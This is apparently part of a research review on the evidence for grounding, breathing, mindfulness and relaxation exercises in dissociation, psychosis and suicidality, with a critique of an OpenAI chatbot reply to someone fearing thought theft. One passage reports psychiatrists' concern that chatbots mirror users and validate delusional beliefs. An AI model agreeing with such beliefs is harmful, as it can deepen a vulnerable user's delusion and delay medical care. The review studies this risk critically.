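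To isolate the effect of grounding, researchers could compare the full program with a version that lacked those three topics, but the trial would have to be very large. After six months, the groups differed in emotion regulation by about 0.7 standard deviations. If grounding contributed a tenth of that, in line with its share of the topics, the trial would need to detect a difference of 0.07. Under a common rule of thumb, 16 divided by the square of the difference, each group would need about 3,300 people. It would be much easier to test the exercise directly by measuring how quickly people reorient during a dissociative episode with and without it.

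Bækkelund and colleagues tested a different program in Norway. They randomly assigned 59 patients with severe dissociative disorders either to 20 group sessions alongside their usual individual therapy or to individual therapy alone while they waited for a group. Every session included guided exercises for handling symptoms, such as grounding or imagining a safe place. When the first groups finished, their members were functioning no better than the patients still waiting, and their dissociation had barely changed.

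Functioning improved in the six months after the group ended, but by then the patients on the waiting list had started their own sessions, so the trial could not show whether the group caused the improvement. Fourteen patients dropped out, mostly while attending the groups, and they had scored much higher on a dissociation questionnaire at the start than those who stayed. We can't tell whether the sessions were too much for them or whether people who dissociate a lot struggle to keep any regular appointment.

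### A smell or sound can be a reminder

The most straightforward risk of grounding is that it can direct someone's attention to a reminder of their trauma. A man who survived a house fire may do well when naming things he can see and feel, then notice the smell of a neighbour burning leaves when he is asked what he can smell. Exercises that supply a sensation carry the same risk. Hammond and Brown list strong scents and music among common techniques, and either could be part of a traumatic memory.

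Clinicians report this problem, but researchers have not established how often it happens. Hammond and Brown tell therapists to watch how patients react, because patients may not know their own triggers, so asking "Is there anything that upsets you?" beforehand can miss some cases. A therapist can see someone flinch and switch to something else. A chatbot could instead let the person choose which senses to use, and ask after one or two items whether the exercise is helping.

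The exercise also depends on the present being safer than whatever is on the person's mind. This is usually true for someone worrying about an exam. But if a woman is hiding in a bathroom from a violent partner, the sounds she can hear are coming from the danger itself, and grounding would waste time she may need to get help. This is clear without a trial, and such danger is effectively an absolute contraindication to offering the exercise instead of help with getting safe.

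Hammond and Brown's guidelines also recommend practising grounding when the patient is calm, and warning them that it may not work at once. Cleveland Clinic advises practising regularly and starting the exercise before feelings intensify. Chatbots, however, usually introduce it when someone is already very distressed. No trial has tested this advice by comparing practised with unpractised users, but the advice is still a reason not to treat a failed first attempt as a sign that the person is beyond help.

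### Grounding as avoidance in trauma therapy

Therapists disagree about whether to use grounding while a patient is confronting a traumatic memory. Many treat it as a way to keep the patient present. Others think it lets the patient escape the memory, like a safety behaviour in panic disorder.

*Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) describes a form of CBT based on the second view. If a patient goes numb, loses the use of their legs or says that another identity has taken over, the therapist calls this avoidance and encourages them to return to the memory. The therapist deliberately offers no grounding or relaxation. The published evidence for using this treatment in dissociative identity disorder (DID) comes from a single patient, who no longer met the criteria for DID or PTSD six months later. That is encouraging, but one recovery doesn't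 show that leaving out grounding helped.

Bachrach and Huntjens also cite studies in which people with PTSD from childhood trauma did well in trauma-focused therapy without first going through a stabilisation phase, the months of coping-skills training that often come before it. These studies are not evidence for or against brief grounding, such as looking around the room for ten seconds when a memory becomes overwhelming, which patients can do without a stabilisation phase.

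They go further about the Norwegian trial, suggesting that its stabilisation group may have had adverse effects by implying that patients were not ready to face their trauma. They point out that PTSD symptoms improved among patients assigned to therapy without the group, but not among those who attended it. They seem to have misread the timing. The patients on the waiting list later attended the same group, and Bækkelund and colleagues report that their PTSD symptoms improved only after that.

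Reducing dissociation might also make therapy more effective. *Is dissociation predicting the efficacy of psychological therapies for PTSD?* reports a trial of two trauma therapies in 193 women who had been abused as children. Those who dissociated more at the start benefited less, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of their PTSD. If dissociation stops people from learning that a memory can't hurt them, grounding might help them keep learning. But dissociation could instead be a sign of some other problem that makes treatment harder, and this finding doesn't show whether grounding would have helped.

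The idea that grounding undermines trauma therapy is a clinical view with some theoretical support, but no one has tested it directly. It matters little for someone having a flashback on a bus, because they aren't in the middle of planned treatment. It matters more when someone tells a chatbot that they want to calm down and that their therapist has asked them to listen to a recording of themselves describing the trauma. Before offering an exercise that might cut the task short, the chatbot should ask what the therapist told them to do if they became upset.

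### Whether noticing the body deepens detachment

Being told to notice their bodies might disturb people who feel detached from them. Someone whose hands already seem to belong to a stranger could look closely at them and feel even less real. MVCC's *Grounding Practices to Reduce Anxiety*, a college handout for teachers, similarly warns, without giving figures, that people with intrusive thoughts or a history of trauma or dissociation may become more anxious during relaxation practices.

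A laboratory study suggests one way this might happen. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) compared gazing at one's own reflection, which can bring on mild dissociation, with watching a video of natural scenery. The video was meant as a neutral comparison, but it increased dissociation about as much. The researchers suggest that narrowing attention to follow instructions might itself produce dissociation, although people may also just have become absorbed in the video.

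Neither task was a grounding exercise, and 5-4-3-2-1 moves attention from one thing to the next instead of fixing it in one place. If narrow attention is the problem, a long stare at one object would be riskier than a quick look around the room. Only one condition in the study also weakened people's sense of control over their actions, so the dissociation the video produced may have been milder or of a different kind.

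Some clinical reports count against the claim that noticing the body deepens detachment. Shuper Engelhard and colleagues list a case in which a woman with dissociative identity disorder stamped her feet on the ground during movement therapy and became less anxious. Several of the works that Hammond and Brown reviewed also credit grounding with improving body awareness, which people who dissociate often lack. These are case reports with no comparison, and therapists seldom publish their failures. The claim is therefore a conjecture, and noticing the body may deepen detachment in some people and reduce it in others.

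### Body scans and mindful breathing

The question matters most for exercises that deliberately turn attention inward. In a body scan, a person moves their attention slowly through the body and observes what they feel in each part. In mindful breathing, unlike slow breathing, they follow the breath without changing it. Chatbots can easily suggest body scans or mindful breathing as if they were grounding exercises.

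In the trial by Sandkühler and colleagues, mindful breathing had the largest short-term effect of 12 exercises for anxious adults in general. It lowered anxiety by 9.5 points more than carrying on as usual did, about three times the effect of belly breathing. This result and the trial in which slow breathing worked no better than a placebo at an ordinary pace both suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on breathing slowly. However, Sandkühler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hunt and colleagues in which belly breathing relieved stress more than mindful breathing, though more spiritual participants benefited more from mindful breathing.

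The body scan asked people to find the physical signs of their anxiety and observe them with curiosity. It lowered anxiety by 6.3 points more than carrying on as usual, close to the result for "dropping anchor", so paying attention to unpleasant sensations did not make these participants worse on average. The exercise also included a little belly breathing and some rethinking of what the sensations meant, and either could have helped.

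No participant reported an adverse effect, but the trial was not well designed to find any. Feedback was optional and the analysis covered only people who finished, so it would have missed someone who became frightened halfway through a body scan and closed the page. Even if all 68 people in the body-scan analysis would have reported any harm, finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people). When researchers in the Stanford trial of short breathing exercises and meditation asked participants afterwards about bad experiences, 10% reported some.

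Estimates of harm from meditation depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. An open question such as "Did anything go wrong?" misses people who felt unreal for an hour but assumed it was part of the exercise. A checklist of specific experiences catches them, but it also counts brief discomfort that people did not mind. Estimates would be more useful if researchers recorded how long each experience lasted and whether it interfered with the person's life, and asked the same questions of a group that had not meditated.

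Mindfulness is often part of successful trauma treatment. Dialectical behaviour therapy teaches it as a core skill, partly to help patients stay present when they would otherwise dissociate. Bachrach and Huntjens cite a randomised trial in which a residential version for PTSD reduced symptoms by 1.5 standard deviations more than usual care did for patients on a waiting list. That program also had patients confront their traumatic memories, which is an effective treatment on its own, so the trial doesn't show how much mindfulness contributed.

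Mindfulness has also been part of treatment for severe dissociation. Bachrach and Huntjens describe a study in which five patients with dissociative identity disorder had therapy that included awareness of physical sensations. Six months after treatment, none met the criteria for the disorder, and patients said that mindfulness techniques helped them control dominating identities. Four had 18 to 22 sessions, and the fifth, who had prominent suicidal thoughts, had 42. The study had no control group.

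Those patients learned mindfulness over many weeks with a therapist who could reorder or repeat sessions. Online programs offer less support. In *Mindfulness and Metta-based Trauma Therapy (MMTT)*, Frewen, Rogers and colleagues (2015) developed an online program for people with trauma-related problems and tried it with 177 people recruited online. The program combined mindfulness with meditations on kindness. This proof-of-concept study was meant to find out whether such a program was workable before anyone compared it with other treatments.

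Hammond and Brown warn that mindfulness may be harmful during a dissociative episode because it relies on complex thinking and memory, which may be unavailable then. They say it could be appropriate once the person has settled. Their argument is a conjecture based on theory, and mindful breathing seems to require less thinking than they imply. But it is compatible with the good results from therapy, because learning a skill over several weeks is very different from trying it for the first time while feeling unreal.

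On this evidence, a history of trauma is not a contraindication to mindfulness, and current dissociation is at most a relative one. Still, a body scan is a poor first exercise for someone who tells a chatbot that their body doesn't feel like theirs. Looking around the room with open eyes is easier to stop and draws less attention to what is frightening them. If that makes them feel further away, the chatbot should drop the exercise and keep talking with them rather than move on to the next sense in the list.

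## Calming exercises and reality statements in psychosis

In studies of people with schizophrenia, a long-term illness that involves psychosis, relaxation exercises have helped on average, so psychosis is not a reason to avoid them. But most participants took antipsychotic medication and were under clinicians' care. Someone who tells a chatbot that planes are stealing their thoughts may have no diagnosis, medication or doctor. The main danger is that a calming exercise takes the place of a medical assessment.

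### Relaxation in people with schizophrenia

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of relaxation techniques* (Schlößer, Theisen et al., 2026) combined 24 randomised trials with a total of 1,292 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Thirteen trials tested yoga, four tested mindfulness, and three tested progressive muscle relaxation, in which people tense and then release one muscle group at a time. The rest tested tai chi, qigong or biofeedback. Breathing exercises were eligible, but no trial tested one on its own, and none tested sensory grounding.

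After treatment, anxiety was 0.78 standard deviations lower in the relaxation groups than in the control groups, though only three trials measured it. Across 18 trials, symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations were 0.39 standard deviations lower. Relaxation therefore probably does not commonly make psychosis worse.

Among inpatients, the benefit for general symptoms was not statistically significant. But the estimate was 0.41 standard deviations, the same as for all patients, so the inpatient trials may have had too few people to detect it. For delusions and hallucinations, the estimated benefit was smaller in inpatients (0.25) than in outpatients (0.58). Schlößer and colleagues suggest that people whose condition has stabilised may have more mental capacity for the exercises.

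They also conclude that the techniques are safe, especially for people taking medication. That is too strong, because none of the 24 trials actively looked for adverse effects, and 14 had a high risk of bias. Poor safety reporting is common in this field. According to *Digital Therapeutics for People with Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, only 12 of 38 papers on digital treatments gave any safety data.

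The trial most like a one-off suggestion from a chatbot took place on an acute psychiatric ward. In *Effects of progressive muscle relaxation on state anxiety and subjective well-being*, Vancampfort, de Hert and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 64 patients with schizophrenia to 25 minutes of muscle relaxation or 25 minutes of rest, during which they could read. Afterwards, the relaxation group was less anxious by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large difference.

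However, the patients knew which treatment they were getting, and Schlößer and colleagues could use results from only 52 of them. Another 24 eligible patients never entered the trial, and the most suspicious patients may have been among them. Only 27 people did the relaxation, so even if none had reacted badly, the true rate of bad reactions could be as high as about 11%.

A smaller trial, *Efficacy of progressive muscle relaxation training in reducing anxiety* (2009), found that muscle relaxation also reduced anxiety in acutely ill inpatients in Taiwan. It had only 18 participants, and its summary gives an average anxiety score of −5.8 after treatment, which is impossible on a questionnaire that starts at zero. According to the summary, the usefulness of the training also depends on the patient's mental state at the time, which ward nurses can judge much better than a chatbot.

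### Mindfulness adapted for people who hear voices

Researchers were slow to test mindfulness in psychosis because of reports that intensive meditation had left some people feeling detached from themselves. *The relationship between mindfulness, psychological flexibility, and symptom severity* lists the changes that made it safer: small groups, shorter sessions, simple language and no long silences.

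Chadwick, Strauss and colleagues (2016), in *Group mindfulness-based intervention for distressing voices*, tested a program of this kind with 108 people in England. All had heard distressing voices for at least a year and had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania. Half attended twelve 90-minute group sessions led by two clinical psychologists. Each session began with ten minutes of mindfulness, during which the psychologists spoke often and mentioned psychotic experiences. All participants continued their usual care, which included antipsychotic medication and contact with their care team every two weeks.

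The program did not significantly reduce general distress, the main outcome. But when it ended, people in the groups were less depressed, less distressed by their voices and more able to control them than people receiving only usual care. Six months later, only the difference in depression was still significant. The program also included cognitive therapy, so the trial does not show how much the mindfulness contributed.

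*Can we respond mindfully to distressing voices?* describes an earlier trial by Langer and colleagues of 38 university students with distressing hallucinations, who may be more like chatbot users. Students who took an eight-session mindfulness course ended up 0.88 standard deviations less anxious than those who watched videos about social issues, and the benefit remained 16 weeks later. The course did not significantly reduce their distress.

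*A narrative review of research status and prospects of mindfulness-based interventions* concludes that mindfulness is safe for people with schizophrenia because studies have found no serious adverse effects. But it also describes interviews with eight patients who had completed a mindfulness program, five of whom reported negative experiences such as irritability, depression and fear. Eight people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

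### Psychosis after intensive meditation

The most alarming evidence comes from case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. *Meditation-induced psychosis* (Sharma, Mahapatra and Gupta, 2019) collects 28 published cases. Fourteen of these patients had other possible triggers, such as insomnia, going without food, drug use or a history of mental illness.

*Meditation-Induced Psychosis* (Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma, 2021) describes a 33-year-old man who became psychotic on a meditation retreat in Nepal. Each day he meditated for about 18 hours, ate once and slept for four to five hours. On the sixteenth day he began saying that people were watching him and wanted to harm him. He had also become psychotic nine years earlier, after ten days of similar meditation, and had been well in between.

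*Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman whose symptoms began three days into a retreat. She believed that only her death could save her family. The paper calls her "previously healthy", but she had had a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier. She recovered within six days of starting antipsychotic medication.

Case reports can identify a possible danger, but they cannot show how common it is, because they leave out the people who meditated and stayed well. They also cannot rule out coincidence. Suppose one adult in 4,000 develops psychosis each year and a million people attend a ten-day retreat. Even if meditation had no effect, about seven would become psychotic during the retreat (1,000,000/4,000 × 10/365).

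The case in Nepal is harder to explain as a coincidence because the man became ill after both retreats. But he was also short of sleep and food, at least during the second retreat. Joshi and colleagues rated the link with meditation as only "possible", using a scale designed for drug reactions.

These cases are a good reason for someone who has had psychosis to avoid intensive retreats. They are little evidence about a breathing exercise that lasts a minute or two, since the man in Nepal had meditated for more than 250 hours before his symptoms returned.

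### How a calming exercise can go wrong

Offering a calming exercise implies that the problem is stress. Stress can contribute to psychosis, but a person's belief that someone is inserting thoughts into their mind can also be the first sign of schizophrenia or a physical illness, and a doctor needs to find out the cause. If the person feels calmer after ten slow breaths, they may decide that it was only stress and not see a doctor.

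The exercise could also become part of the delusion. A man who thinks his neighbours are beaming thoughts into his head might conclude that slow breathing blocks the beam, or that the numbers four and six are a code. Grounding has a similar risk for people who find hidden meanings in what they see and hear. In *Describing the indescribable* (2020), by Černis, Freeman and Ehlers, a man with schizophrenia said that he sometimes heard things and felt "as if somebody's trying to communicate with me". If he were asked to name three sounds, he might interpret them as messages. This is a guess, since he was not talking about a grounding exercise, but it is a reason to leave sounds out when someone already feels watched.

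### What a delay in treatment costs

People with psychosis tend to have fewer symptoms and better everyday functioning when they are treated sooner, according to research summarised in *Mind the delay*. *Medications for psychosis in people with schizophrenia* cites an average delay of 74 weeks in the United States, compared with an international target of less than 12.

That article goes beyond the evidence when it compares psychosis to a stroke, in which every minute of delay damages the brain. Psychosis that comes on slowly may be harder to notice and harder to treat, so a long delay could go with a poor outcome without causing it. Not every study finds a link between delay and outcome. *Effects of duration of untreated psychosis on long-term outcome* found no significant difference in recovery between patients with short and long delays, but it had only about 100 patients, and just 20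 of them had started treatment within six months.

Better evidence would come from shortening the delay before treatment and seeing whether outcomes improve. *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* reports that one project, the Treatment and Intervention in Psychosis study, shortened the delay and found effects on people's functioning ten years later. But Oliver, Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Reduce the Duration of Untreated Psychosis?*, reviewed 16 controlled studies of ways to reduce the delay and described the results as highly inconsistent.

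Prompt treatment is worthwhile even if a delay does no lasting damage, because people stay ill while they wait. *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis* cites a meta-analysis of trials with more than 28,000 people, in which antipsychotic drugs reduced symptoms and improved quality of life more than a placebo did.

A two-minute exercise adds almost nothing to a delay of 74 weeks, but it matters if it stops the person from seeking help. For example, a frightened student who was about to ring her parents may decide after the exercise that she no longer needs to. A chatbot can reduce this risk by recommending an assessment before it offers an exercise, and by making clear that the person still needs the assessment even if they feel calmer.

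### When psychosis and dissociation overlap

Černis and colleagues interviewed 12 patients in England with a psychotic disorder who had also experienced dissociation. Some said that paranoia made them anxious and that the anxiety brought on dissociation. For others, feeling unreal came first and made them paranoid. Several compared the experience to being trapped in a simulation or a video game, and some people could come to believe such a comparison literally.

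Distraction was one of the most common ways participants came out of an episode, particularly when someone talked to them directly. Being alone and focusing on their own thoughts could bring episodes on. One participant used a box of sensory objects, including something that felt like her grandmother's dog's ears, which "always seems to bring me back". Others said that grounding might only shorten an episode, or that they forgot their coping techniques once it had begun, including one who forgot that she could phone her nurse.

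The researchers chose these 12 people because they had dissociated, so the interviews don't show how common the overlap is. Still, the overlap is a reason for a chatbot not to treat "nothing is real" as a clear sign of either condition. It could ask whether the world only *feels* unreal or whether the person believes it has been replaced. The answer may change, since participants' certainty about their explanations rose and fell over time.

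A chatbot can also talk to someone directly, but the participants were describing other people, and someone reading a chatbot's messages may still be alone. Asking whether anyone is nearby and suggesting the user go and sit with that person would probably help more.

### Denying, agreeing or responding to the fear

A flat denial can also be a script. A chatbot could say "Nobody can put thoughts in your head" to anyone who reports thought insertion. The statement is true, and it may help someone who already half doubts the belief. But in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025), James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies, says that people with delusions "think it's reality". To them, a denial may sound like ignorance, or like evidence that the chatbot is part of a plot.

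The family of the man in Nepal told him that his suspicions were untrue and that they couldn't hear the voices. He did not believe them and went on accusing his wife of plotting to poison him. This does not prove that their denials made him worse, because he was severely ill and might have rejected anything they said.

Agreeing with the belief is riskier. Psychiatrists told Hart that chatbots tend to mirror users' language and validate their assumptions, which can strengthen a delusion. Most of the evidence comes from anecdotes and news stories, and the psychiatrist John Torous doubts that a chatbot could cause psychosis in someone with no other risk factors. Even so, agreeing that planes are stealing someone's thoughts has no obvious benefit over a sympathetic reply that doesn't agree.

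Clinicians often recommend responding to the emotion without arguing about the belief or agreeing with it. A chatbot might write, "That sounds terrifying, and I'm glad you told me. Have you been able to sleep?" This keeps the conversation going and may reveal something a doctor needs to know.

Therapists who treat psychosis eventually discuss the beliefs themselves, but usually by asking questions. In the trial by Chadwick and colleagues, the psychologists helped people examine whether their voices were as powerful as they seemed. *Talk-based approaches to support people who are distressed* describes another method, acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people practise noticing what a voice says without answering or obeying it.

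*Psychological Therapies for Auditory Hallucinations (Voices)* reports that CBT for psychosis reduces delusions and hallucinations by about 0.25 to 0.47 standard deviations. In the trials, patients had many sessions with a trained therapist, usually alongside medication, so the results don't show that one careful question from a chatbot works better than a denial.

If a chatbot responds only to the emotion, with "that must be terrifying", someone who has just described the planes may take it as agreement. If the person asks whether the chatbot believes them, it should answer honestly, with something like "I believe that you're frightened and that this feels real. I don't think planes can take your thoughts, and I'd like a doctor to help work out what's happening." This reply denies the belief, but it answers a question the person asked and gives them a reason to get help.

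Ricardo Twumasi, a lecturer in psychosis studies, suggested to Hart that users could set boundaries for a chatbot in advance, while they are well. Someone who has had psychosis before may know whether a blunt correction helps them. Setting boundaries in advance would not help a person having a first episode.

### Assessing OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's published reply to the user who feared the aircraft rightly begins by taking their fear seriously, but it then denies the belief before asking anything about it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs, but a reply can do that without opening with a denial. Asking how certain the user is, or how long this has been going on, would have been a better start.

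The explanation that follows is the weakest part of the reply. It attributes the experience to stress and describes it as possibly "a sign your brain is overloaded". Telling the user that they aren't "crazy" may reduce shame. But the reply doesn't mention that a belief in stolen thoughts needs prompt medical attention, and it includes no questions about sleep, drugs or earlier episodes. It also includes the line "You're paying very close attention" and describes what the user saw as "something unusual". Someone who thinks they are being watched could take both as support for that belief.

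The grounding steps direct attention outwards, which makes more sense for this user than a body scan, and pressing the feet against the floor is unlikely to do harm. Asking the user to identify three sounds is riskier, because they may find messages in them. A few slow breaths are probably safe, but the relaxation trials in schizophrenia did not test this exercise by itself. The evidence is therefore too weak for the reply's confident claim that the steps help the brain "shift from fear mode back into the present".

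The reply is right to suggest a professional, a relative or a doctor, but it makes this sound optional. It recommends a doctor "if these thoughts keep scaring you", so a user who feels calmer after the breathing exercise could reasonably decide not to see one. The user is also asking how to stop an attack, and may not see how a doctor would help. The reply could have given a reason they might accept while still holding the belief, for example that they are frightened and exhausted and a doctor can help with that today. It should also have asked whether they were safe and whether anyone was with them.

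"Let's keep talking" fits the finding that conversation can help people out of dissociation, and abruptly ending the chat could leave a terrified person alone. But the psychiatrist Nina Vasan told Hart that when chatbots reinforce delusions, the time spent with them seems to be the biggest factor, and this user had already sent many messages. The reply ends with a question about which part is most frightening, which may draw out more detail about the planes. A better reply would offer to keep talking while the user contacts someone who can come over or take them to a doctor.

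Clinicians might disagree with parts of this assessment. Experts who judged for OpenAI whether its models' replies were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. The experts also judged only the text of the replies, so their ratings can't show whether users went on to see a doctor.

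## Coping exercises for people who are suicidal or self-harm

In a trial of nearly 19,000 patients with frequent suicidal thoughts, those offered an online course in coping skills harmed themselves more often than those offered nothing extra. One of the four skills was slow, paced breathing. But few patients got far enough into the course to learn it, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering such exercises than about the effect of doing them.

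### The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial that Gregory Simon and colleagues ran in four US health systems. Patients there regularly fill in a questionnaire that asks how often they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The researchers identified 18,882 adult outpatients who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" and randomly assigned them to three groups.

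The researchers never contacted patients in the usual-care group. They offered a second group care management, in which a clinician regularly assessed patients' suicide risk, mostly through online messages, and encouraged them to keep up their treatment. They offered the rest an online course in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), an intensive treatment for people who repeatedly self-harm or feel suicidal. Both programs lasted up to a year and were in addition to usual care.

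*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the course, which taught paced breathing, mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion (observing the sensations that come with a painful feeling) and opposite action (doing the opposite of what a painful feeling urges). Each skill had teaching videos, worksheets and examples from people who had been suicidal. Coaches sent messages encouraging patients to practise. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention* (Whiteside, Richards and Simon, 2021) reports a pilot with 60 patients, in which patients were told to make the exhale longer than the inhale, as in OpenAI's example.

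Over 18 months, 206 people in the course group harmed themselves, compared with 172 in care management and 162 in usual care. The estimated risks were 3.9%, 3.3% and 3.1%, so about eight more people in every 1,000 harmed themselves when offered the course than with usual care. Across the trial, 45 people died.

The table gives hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.29 means a rate 29% higher than in usual care. The brackets show 97.5% intervals, which are wider than the usual 95% because the researchers compared two programs with usual care.

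| Outcome | Care management | DBT skills course |
|---|---|---|
| Any self-harm (main outcome) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Self-harm leading to death or hospital | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
| Broader definition, with some injuries not first recorded as self-harm | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

Only the main result for the course has an interval that excludes a ratio of 1 (no difference). The estimate for severe self-harm is slightly higher, but its interval runs from a 6% reduction to a 91% increase.

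### Why the course group did worse

The difference could be due to chance. If the course had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 2% of the time, and the researchers made two such comparisons. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* describes an earlier trial of a low-intensity program. The program group in that trial also had slightly more self-harm, but the difference was not significant. The program seemed to help people who had harmed themselves before and to harm those who hadn't. In the outreach trial, the course's effect did not differ significantly between such groups, so the earlier pattern may not be reliable.

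Low use is another common explanation for the poor result. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) reports that 39% of the patients assigned to the course ever used it or contacted the coach. Only 12% were still involved after three months and 2% after nine. *User-Reported Mechanisms of Change on a Suicide Prevention Website* (Fruhbauerova, Huh and Whiteside, 2025) suggests that this low use, rather than the skills themselves, may be the reason for the poor result. Whiteside helped to run the trial and works for the organisation behind the website. Low use could explain why the course didn't help, but not why self-harm increased, since the videos couldn't have harmed patients who never opened them.

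The course group had about 43 more cases of self-harm than the usual-care rate would predict. The true excess may be much smaller, but if it was that large, the exercises probably didn't cause most of it, because few people reached them. Fruhbauerova and colleagues report that fewer than 10% went beyond the short introductory video. That is at most about 620 people, even if the percentage refers to everyone assigned to the course. To account for all 43 extra cases, the exercises would have had to cause self-harm in about 7% of those 620 people.

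The offer itself could have done harm. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she thinks about death nearly every day, then gets a message saying her health system cares about her, with a link to some videos. She may conclude that this is all the help there is. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes the researchers' suggestion that such limited help left some patients "more discouraged".

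NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that patients who started a program but stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, while those who declined the offer had the lowest. This pattern could be entirely due to who joined and who left. People who felt well may have been more likely to decline, and some may have stopped using a program because they were in hospital after harming themselves. The same pattern appeared in care management, which did not significantly increase self-harm overall.

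The course could also have changed which events reached the medical records. Someone with an encouraging coach might be more willing to go to hospital after self-harm, or to tell a doctor how an injury happened. This bias should matter less for severe events, but the estimate for those was no lower, though it was imprecise. Adding injuries that were not initially recorded as self-harm should also reduce the bias, and it lowered the hazard ratio to 1.17. However, the added injuries probably included accidents, which the course would not affect, so they would pull the ratio towards 1 even if there were no such bias.

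Finally, patients might have used the course instead of seeing someone. The Mental Elf reports that their use of other mental health services did not differ from the usual-care group's, which counts against this, but the records can't show whether they confided less in friends. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) notes that all participants had access to specialist care, and that the programs might work differently for people without it. Many chatbot users may not have that access.

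It is uncertain why the two outreach programs failed to reduce self-harm risk. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggest that the problem may have been how the programs were delivered, not the therapies behind them. Simon blames the lack of immediate feedback, which left the team unable to tell how a patient was taking a message. Patients who didn't reply got up to three rounds of invitations. A chatbot can ask straight away whether a suggestion is helping and drop it if it isn't, but it loses that advantage if it sends an exercise without asking.

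### DBT with a therapist

Full DBT involves far more than four sets of videos. *Efficacy of Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Adolescents at High Risk for Suicide* (2018) randomly assigned 173 adolescents who had attempted suicide to six months of DBT or supportive therapy. Among those assessed at the end, 90% of the DBT group had made no further attempt, compared with 79% of the supportive therapy group, and 54% had not harmed themselves at all, compared with 37%. Both treatments included weekly individual and group sessions with therapists, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

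Between six and twelve months, the groups no longer differed significantly. But *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* describes what appears to be a later analysis of the same trial, in which 49% of the DBT group and 30% of the comparison group were free of self-harm at follow-up. Whether the benefit lasts seems to depend partly on how researchers measure it. *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions to reduce self-harm* cites a meta-analysis in which DBT reduced self-harm and suicidal behaviour by 0.32 standard deviations more than the control conditions did.

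The skills are probably part of the reason. *The use of CAMS and DBT to effectively treat patients* describes a study of 99 women with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. Self-injury without suicidal intent fell more among women whose treatment included weekly skills training than among women who had only DBT's individual therapy. Suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all groups. However, every woman also saw an individual therapist trained in managing a crisis. The study is good evidence for teaching these skills as part of therapy, but not for sending someone a breathing exercise on its own.

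### Brief skills training

The participants in one small trial were more like chatbot users, because they were suicidal but not in treatment. Ward-Ciesielski, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Single-session dialectical behavior therapy skills training versus relaxation training*, recruited adults who had thought about suicide in the past week and had received no mental health treatment in the past month. Each had one session of 45 to 60 minutes, in which a therapist either taught DBT skills, including paced breathing, or talked with them supportively and led a relaxation exercise. The relaxation exercise resembled sensory grounding and included questions such as "Can you feel your hair touching your head?"

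*Comparing brief interventions for suicidal individuals not engaged in treatment* (Ward-Ciesielski, Tidik and colleagues, 2017) reports the results for 93 people. Suicidal thoughts, depression and anxiety fell in both groups over three months, with no significant difference between them. Half the participants contacted other mental health services during that time. Both groups had a session, so the trial can't rule out that participants would have improved without one. It was also too small to detect a modest difference between the groups, or a small rise in self-harm like the one in the outreach trial.

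A more intensive program had better results. *Pragmatic randomised controlled trial of two brief community practice-based interventions for self-harm* (Lockwood, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) studied 82 UK adults who had recently harmed themselves. Some had six one-hour video sessions with a support worker who taught DBT skills. Their average rating of how often they harmed themselves, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5.3 to 2.1, while the average for people on the waiting list fell from 4.6 to 4.0. A broader talking therapy worked about as well, which suggests that regular contact with a person may have mattered as much as the skills.

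Lockwood's trial was small, and follow-up ended after six weeks. Staff allocated people by holding a name in each hand behind their back and having a colleague choose a hand, which is less secure than a computer-generated list. Twelve of the 32 people on the waiting list dropped out, although excluding dropouts from the analysis did not change the results much.

Online help without a therapist has done less well. *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm* (Keyworth, Leather and colleagues, 2025) tested "if-then" plans in 1,040 UK adults who had ever self-harmed. The intervention group matched situations that might tempt them to self-harm with things they could do instead. The control group made similar plans to be more active. Six months later, the groups did not differ significantly in self-injury, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts.

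Low uptake can't explain this result, since 88% of the self-harm group made a plan. A paper version had worked for people in hospital after self-harm, but many of Keyworth's participants had last harmed themselves long before the trial and had less room to improve. The researchers recorded no adverse events, so the trial provides no evidence that brief online help is harmful in general.

Fruhbauerova and colleagues surveyed visitors to NowMattersNow.org, a website that teaches DBT skills through personal stories. Of the 2,309 respondents who said they had arrived with suicidal thoughts, 52% said the thoughts had become less intense. Visitors who found the site helpful most often said it taught them something, distracted them or made them feel less alone.

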